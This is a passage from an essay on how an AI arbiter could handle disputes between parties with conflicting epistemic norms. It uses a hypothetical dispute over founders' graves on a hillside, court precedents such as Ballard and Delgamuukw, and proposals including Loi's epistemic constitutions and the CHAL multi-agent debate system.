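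Abiri is more concerned with who writes the rules. He proposes that institutions with recognised public authority should adopt the rules for important AI systems, explain them in familiar forms, and give people an impartial review of decisions. The explanations should fit what the science and technology scholar Sheila Jasanoff calls a society's "civic epistemology", its trusted ways of testing and presenting public knowledge. This would probably help most residents to understand and challenge the AI. But the district has more than one civic epistemology. The council may be used to a reasoned report with a public comment period, but people who expect the keepers to speak may find it alien.

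### One standard for very many people

Human judges also impose standards on people who reject those standards, but they don't all make the same mistakes. Suppose one arbitrator in five gives oral testimony too little weight. If 100 districts each have their own arbitrator, about 20 will have this problem, and people can compare their decisions with fairer ones from the other 80. If all 100 districts use one AI that has a one in five chance of the same fault, the expected number of unfair districts is still 20, but the actual number will be either 0 or 100. If it is 100, there will be no fairer decisions for comparison. A popular model's standard can affect billions of people in this way.

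The standard is also usually a private choice. Legislatures can change the rules that judges follow, but developers write and revise their own standards for AI. Some companies have tried to make their power more acceptable by copying public institutions. Meta, for example, set up an Oversight Board that reviews decisions about posts and publishes its reasons, much like a court. Abiri thinks such procedures can make decisions less arbitrary but can't justify giving a company so much power over public speech.

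Appeals are a particular weakness because asking the same model again, or another with similar training, may not bring in a different standard. A human reviewer might catch a mistake about the depth of a trench but have no power to change how much weight the AI gives to recitation. If the council has licensed the AI, perhaps only the developer, who took no part in the hearing, can change that weight. The community needs a reviewer who can examine the weighting as well as how the AI applied it.

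Some religious leaders object to AI judgement for reasons that don't depend on whose evidence counts. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that machines can make technical choices among options, but that human beings can also decide. He discussed software that helps judges determine whether prisoners may serve their sentences at home, and argued that human dignity depends on people keeping proper control over AI's choices. In January 2023, Jewish and Muslim leaders signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics, which was launched at the Vatican in 2020. Its signatories ask for explainable systems and for responsibility from those who design and deploy them.

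An elder who shares Francis's objection could reject an AI built entirely on the community's own scripture. She could also reject the council's AI even if it were right about every grave, because better evidence wouldn't address her objection. She might accept a human arbiter who used the AI's findings as advice, provided the arbiter had heard the keepers, was free to disagree with the AI, and was accountable for the decision.

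## How an AI could arbitrate between parties with different norms

An elder who would accept a human arbiter advised by an AI would still want to know what the AI may report and which rules the arbiter will apply. Courts have long faced similar questions, and they usually decide a narrower issue than whose epistemic norms are correct.

### What human tribunals do

The best-known American example is the Supreme Court's *United States v. Ballard* (1944). Guy Ballard, his wife Edna and their son Donald led the I Am movement, which raised money by mail. They claimed that Guy was a divine messenger, and that all three could cure incurable diseases and had already healed hundreds of people. After Guy died, prosecutors charged Edna and Donald with mail fraud. The trial judge told the jurors to ignore whether the claims were true and consider only whether Edna and Donald honestly believed them. The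 jury convicted them both.

An appeals court thought the jury should have considered the truth of the claims as well. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the First Amendment bars juries from deciding whether religious doctrines are true. "Men may believe what they cannot prove," Justice Douglas wrote. If a jury could convict the Ballards because it found their teachings false, another could do the same to people who preach the miracles of the New Testament. Douglas repeated that the freedom to act, unlike the freedom to believe, is not absolute. The Supreme Court sent the case back without deciding other questions the Ballards had raised, including whether a jury may judge sincerity.

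The dissenting judges disagreed about where doctrine ends. Chief Justice Stone thought that if a defendant claimed to have shaken hands with Saint Germain in San Francisco on a particular day, prosecutors could prove that he had never been to San Francisco. Justice Jackson wanted to dismiss the case. He argued that nobody can judge sincerity apart from truth, because the best evidence that someone lied about an event is that it never happened. The claim about the founders' graves belongs to the community's scripture, but it also concerns what is in the ground at a particular site, so Stone would probably have let a court examine the trenches.

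The U.S. Supreme Court's *Jones v. Wolf* (1979) arose from a split in a Presbyterian congregation in Macon, Georgia. Most members left for another denomination, a minority stayed, and both groups claimed the church property. The court ruled that a state doesn't have to defer to the church's authorities. Its judges may apply "neutral principles of law", which means reading deeds, trust statutes and the church's constitution as they would any other documents. But if they can't interpret a document without settling a religious question, they must accept the church authorities' answer. This approach works when a secular question can decide the case. In the hillside example, judges could use a deed to decide who owns the slope, but not to decide who is buried there.

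The closest case to the hillside is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997). Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en peoples claimed 58,000 square kilometres of land. Their evidence that their ancestors had occupied it included the adaawk, the Gitksan Houses' sacred oral traditions about their ancestors and territories. The trial judge refused to admit some of the oral histories, gave others no independent weight, and found too little evidence of occupation. The Supreme Court set those findings aside because a proper assessment of the oral histories might have led to very different ones. It wrote, as quoted by the reference publisher EBSCO, that the law must place such evidence "on an equal footing" with documents.

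The chiefs did not win their land, however. The court ordered a new trial, partly because of a flaw in how the chiefs had framed their claims. It also held that governments may infringe Aboriginal title for important purposes, including infrastructure, but must always consult the people concerned and ordinarily compensate them fairly. In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), the same court added that judges must not give oral history more weight than it can reasonably support. Canadian courts therefore weigh oral history as testimony, as an empiricist could, but an elder for whom Tradition is a basic norm would be asking them to do more than weigh it.

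People can also choose a religious tribunal. Two Jewish business partners can agree in writing to take their disputes to a rabbinical court, and American courts will generally enforce its award without reviewing whether the rabbis applied religious law correctly. But they can refuse to enforce it if someone signed under duress or did not get a fair hearing. New York courts also make the final decision on child custody, since the child never signed the agreement. Ontario went further in 2006 and made family arbitration binding only if the arbitrator applies Canadian law.

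### Five designs and what each assumes

The simplest design for an AI arbiter applies one empiricist standard to everyone. Marchal and colleagues argue that people should trust such an AI only if it is demonstrably competent, open to falsification and well behaved in how it handles knowledge. They also want AI systems to be calibrated to both individual and collective epistemic norms. But on the hillside, the elders' norms conflict with the wider district's, so no AI could fully match both.

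This design assumes that what surveyors have learned elsewhere also holds on this slope. It can fail even by its own standards if the AI excludes a source it ought to weigh, as the trial judge did in British Columbia. Suppose the founders are equally likely to be buried on any of 21 slopes, and an empty survey is 20 times as likely on a slope without graves as on one with them. An AI that ignores the recitation gives this slope a 1 in 21 chance of being the burial site, which falls to about 0.25% after one empty survey. If the AI instead treats the recitation as testimony with a 95% chance of surviving each of eleven handovers, the chance is 57% before the survey and about 6% after it.

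With the earlier threshold of 2% for sending the road round the slope, weighing the recitation would change the route.

With **relative verdicts**, the AI reports what follows from each side's norms, as a relativist would. It has to assume that it can state the community's norms correctly, although much of what it has learned about them may come from outsiders. The community may also have no single verdict, since an elder whose trust in scripture is derived could reach a much lower figure than one whose trust is basic. Someone has to decide which groups get their own verdict. If the verdicts support different routes, the council will probably choose the one it already preferred.

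An AI that **refuses to rule on doctrine** follows *Ballard*. It would report that the trenches were empty and that bones would have survived in this soil, but would not say whether God hides the founders' graves. This restraint does little harm when the decision doesn't depend on the doctrine. But the design requires a line between doctrine and fact, which the judges in *Ballard* could not agree on. The community could call any awkward factual question doctrine if the AI let it draw the line, while the operators, if they drew it, might treat something the elders consider holy as a question of fact.

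An AI can also decide the case indirectly by refusing to answer. If the council may build unless someone proves that there are graves, the road will go over the slope. It will go around the slope if the council must first prove that there are none. The dispute is then settled by the rule about the burden of proof, whose author may not have considered the founders.

The parties could **agree on procedures beforehand**, as in religious arbitration. Before anyone digs, they could settle where the trenches go, how to test the soil, and what the council will do after each possible result. An elder could accept a starting figure of 57% for this purpose without believing it, just as a prosecutor accepts the presumption of innocence while believing the defendant is guilty.

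The parties still have to share some norms, such as keeping agreements and reading them honestly. The agreement means little if the community signed because the council would otherwise have built at once. It may also fail to cover a problem nobody foresaw, such as acidic soil. An elder who thinks no trench could count as evidence has no reason to accept a test by digging, though she might agree to other terms, such as a wide strip of protected ground.

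### Building on the Ottoman Mecelle

Rules can also be fixed in advance without the parties' agreement. *Towards a New Grammar of Reasoning for Artificial Legal Intelligence* (Kardeş, Göksu and Yaylalı, 2026) proposes a legal AI framework named after the Mecelle, the nineteenth-century Ottoman civil code. Ottoman judges had considerable freedom in interpreting Islamic law, and the Mecelle reduced it by giving them a common written text. Kardeş and colleagues, who work for the company NewMind AI, see a similar problem today because AI systems with different design assumptions can reach different legal results.

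The Mecellem framework would connect statutes, precedents and documents in a network of defined legal concepts. It separates public rules, such as legislation, from the particulars of a case, such as the parties' intentions and commercial customs. It is meant to produce reasoning that people can audit and contest. It draws on the Mecelle, the Ottoman civil code, mainly for the idea of constraining interpretation with a systematic text. The proposal does not include having an AI apply Ottoman rules of evidence.

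Those rules show that a fixed text can still favor one party. Under Article 76 of the Mecelle, the party who affirms something must bring evidence, and the party who denies it takes an oath. The elders affirm that there are graves on the hillside, so they would have to prove it, while the council would only have to swear that there are none. Because the rule is written, the elders can see this in advance and object, which they couldn't do with a preference hidden in a model's training. They would still need someone with the power to change the rule.

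### A panel, and who judges it

The last design is **a panel of AI systems with different norms**, which seems fair because each side has a representative. The panel also needs a rule for combining its members' answers, and that rule can affect the outcome more than the membership does.

Suppose one system gives a 6% chance of graves and another, built on the community's norms, gives 98%. Their average is 52%. If two more systems from surveyors who found nothing also gave 6%, a majority vote would be three to one against graves, but the average would still be 29%. Any member who is nearly certain can shift the average a lot, even a lone dissenter who would have almost no influence on a vote.

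The panel could instead debate before a judge. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) presents such a system, called CHAL. Its debaters can take any of twelve epistemic positions, including Empiricist, which requires sensory or experimental evidence, and Supernaturalist, which accepts faith and revelation as legitimate sources of knowledge.

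A debate runs as follows.

1. Each debater writes down a thesis and the definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims behind it. It gives each of these supporting parts a strength between 0 and 1, and none may be stronger than the weakest thing it depends on.
2. The debaters challenge one another's positions, and each defends its own.
3. A separate AI judge scores both sides of every exchange for logic and ethics, using a logical system and an ethical system that the user has chosen and weighted.
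4. If one side's weighted score leads by a set margin, that side wins the exchange. Otherwise it stays unresolved.
5. Debaters must weaken a part of their position when a challenge to it succeeds. They then revise the rest, and a new round begins.

Giovannelli and Kent had the Empiricist and the Supernaturalist debate whether free will exists, ten times under each of three judges. All the participants ran on o4-mini, an OpenAI model from 2025. The Empiricist won eight debates when the judge scored only logic, and all ten when logic and duty-based ethics counted equally. The Supernaturalist won nine when only ethics counted, though its arguments were much the same. The judge left 73% of exchanges unresolved in the ethics-only debates, compared with 8% when only logic counted, because the debaters seldom disagreed about ethics.

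In one exchange, the judge's norms determined the ruling. The Supernaturalist had assigned a strength of 0.6 to the assumption that there is a non-physical soul. The Empiricist objected that a soul is improbable to begin with and that no replicable data support it. The Supernaturalist appealed to consciousness and moral facts, but the judge ruled against the Supernaturalist because these arguments did not overcome the low starting probability. The debaters disagreed about that starting probability, and the judge simply adopted the Empiricist's view.

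CHAL's format also favours some norms before the judge scores anything. Every claim must come with a prediction that could turn out false. The strength of a thesis is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims. A keeper whose only claim is a recitation with a strength of 0.98 could get no higher than 0.49, while a surveyor with four claims averaging 0.8 would get 0.64. This formula would penalise a community that relies on a single, very trusted source, though it may be a sensible way to reward breadth in a philosophical debate.

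The Supernaturalist adapted to the logic judge. Over five rounds, its evidence rose from an average of 2 pieces to 8.7, and it often ended up arguing from neuroscience. An elder whose representative did this might reasonably say that nobody was representing the community any more. Giovannelli and Kent claim only that their judge finds the position most defensible under the chosen standard, not that it finds the truth. CHAL would be useful to a council because it makes that standard visible and lets people see what happens when they change it. But ten debates about free will with one model can't show how such a panel would handle a question with a checkable answer.

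### Whether procedural norms escape the circle

All five designs need rules that someone has chosen. Loi contrasts two kinds of "epistemic constitution", or set of rules for how an AI should form and express beliefs. A Platonic constitution assumes there is a privileged standard of correct reasoning and requires the AI to meet it, to judge arguments without regard to who makes them, and to treat departures from the standard as errors. A Liberal constitution privileges no standard. It sets out procedures that keep shared inquiry working and lets people go on arguing about what good reasoning is.

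Loi thinks the Platonic approach suits proofs and other things that people can inspect directly, but prefers the Liberal one for testimony. A Platonic designer could write rules about when a speaker's position should count as evidence, but Loi argues that what people risk by speaking out varies so much between settings that the list of rules would never end. An AI modelled on a code like the Mecelle would have the same difficulty.

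Loi's Liberal constitution has eight principles. The AI should make its reasons available, show where its claims come from, and answer challenges with reasons. It should revise its policies when it has good grounds but not under mere pressure, and represent each side of a disagreement fairly. It should also express suitable confidence, give the same verdict when only the framing changes, and give extra credit to testimony that took a real sacrifice to offer. Loi accepts that two systems following all eight could still reach different verdicts.

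The elders could endorse most of these principles without ranking excavation above recitation, because they want the AI to describe their tradition correctly and answer their objections. If it didn't, they could use the principles to complain.

The test meant to justify the principles is also circular. Loi adapts it from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who held that moral principles must be ones nobody could reasonably reject. For Loi, an epistemic policy is acceptable if people who share the goal of a cooperative and self-correcting environment for inquiry could not reasonably reject it. Keepers who once changed the recitation after well-diggers found a tomb might share that goal. An elder who believes that revelation about the founders is beyond correction does not, at least on this subject, so her objection doesn't count under the test. If she asks why self-correction should be the goal,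 the natural answer is that people make mistakes and need to find them, but she denies that this applies to revelation.

Applying the principles raises the same difficulty. Checking whether an AI's confidence about graves is calibrated would again require a set of correct answers, which the developers would take from excavation reports. Procedural norms therefore move the circularity without removing it. They are still worth using because many more people accept that an arbiter should give reasons and correct its mistakes than accept any particular ranking of excavation and scripture as evidence. A dispute over how the AI treated someone is also easier to settle than one over the foundations of knowledge.

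Loi grants that rules for an AI's own reasoning are not enough, and that the AI also needs experiments, debate and outside checks. For an arbiter, those outside checks should include checks by people from the community it is judging.

### When deference would harm someone else

Tolerance is much easier to defend when people bear the consequences of their own norms than when someone else does. *Ballard* cites *Prince v. Massachusetts*, decided less than three months earlier, in which the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a Jehovah's Witness whose nine-year-old ward had offered religious magazines on the street. The court wrote that parents may be "free to become martyrs themselves" but may not make martyrs of their children. In 1968 the court affirmed a ruling that allowed judges in Washington State to order blood transfusions for children whose Jehovah's Witness parents objected.

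Suppose a hospital asks an AI about a child who has lost a lot of blood. The AI estimates a 95% chance of survival with a transfusion and 40% without. The parents believe that God forbids transfusions and will protect the child. A verdict relative to each side's norms would give the judge both views but no help in choosing between them. The two sides couldn't settle the case by agreeing on a procedure, because the parents can't sign away the child's interest in staying alive. If a panel averaged its members' answers, a system that gave the child a 100% chance of being saved by prayer could make the danger look much smaller than it is.

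Refusing to rule on doctrine works better here. The AI can report the medical estimates without saying what God forbids, and the judge can order the transfusion based on those estimates. But the result isn't neutral, because parents who think a transfusion could deprive their child of eternal life fear something worse than death, and the judge acts as if that harm either won't happen or can't be considered in court. No procedure could make the order acceptable to them by their own norms.

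The judge can still give reasons for ordering treatment. The child has not chosen the parents' norms and must survive to be able to adopt or reject them later. These reasons are strongest when the harm is grave and the evidence comes from outcomes in similar patients. They are much weaker when the treatment's benefit is small or doubtful, and they don't apply to a competent adult who refuses blood. An AI that recommends treatment should therefore also tell the judge how large the benefit is and how uncertain that estimate is.

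### The hillside under each design

We can now use the hillside example to compare the designs. Suppose soil tests have shown that bones would survive there, the AI weighs the recitation as testimony, and the community's estimate is that of an elder who initially put the chance of graves at 99.9%. The road will go around the hillside if the chance of graves is above 2%.

| Design | After one empty survey | After two independent empty surveys |
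|---|---|---|
| One empiricist standard | 6% chance of graves: detour | 0.3%: direct route |
| Relative verdicts | 6% and 98%: both sides favour the detour | 0.3% and 71%: the council must choose |
| No ruling on doctrine | Burden of proof decides | Burden of proof decides |
| Procedure requiring two surveys | No decision yet | Direct route |
| Panel of two, averaged | 52%: detour | 36%: detour |
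| Panel with two empiricist systems and one built on the community's norms, by majority | "No graves": direct route | "No graves": direct route |

After one survey, both sides' estimates favour the detour, but the majority vote hides this by reporting a 6% risk of graves as "no graves". After two surveys, the designs do conflict. If the panel averages its estimates, a single member that puts the risk at 71% keeps the road off the slope unless at least 42 systems that put it at 0.3% join the other side.

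The best arrangement for this dispute probably combines several of the designs. The council and the community should first try to agree on the soil tests, a second survey by a different team, and what will follow from each result. The keepers should choose some of the places to dig. The AI should then estimate the chance of graves by empiricist standards and publish its calculation, including the weight it gives the recitation, so that the elders can challenge the 95% figure or any other. The council should print the community's position beside this estimate, in words the elders have approved. The AI should say nothing about whether God hides graves. A human arbiter should hear the keepers, take responsibility for the decision, and have the power to change the weights.

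If the parties can't agree on a procedure, the arbiter should still use the empiricist estimate to apply the bylaw. The bylaw protects graves because they contain bodies, and the community uses empiricist standards when it looks for anything else in the ground. These reasons won't satisfy an elder who makes an exception for the founders, and the arbiter should tell her plainly that the decision rests on a norm she rejects.

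After one empty survey, the council should reroute or delay the road. After two, with sound soil tests, the bylaw no longer blocks the road. The council would then have to decide separately whether to protect the slope as sacred ground. As in *Delgamuukw*, it should consult the community first and offer compensation if it builds. It should also let the keepers watch the digging, and stop the work if anyone finds a bone.
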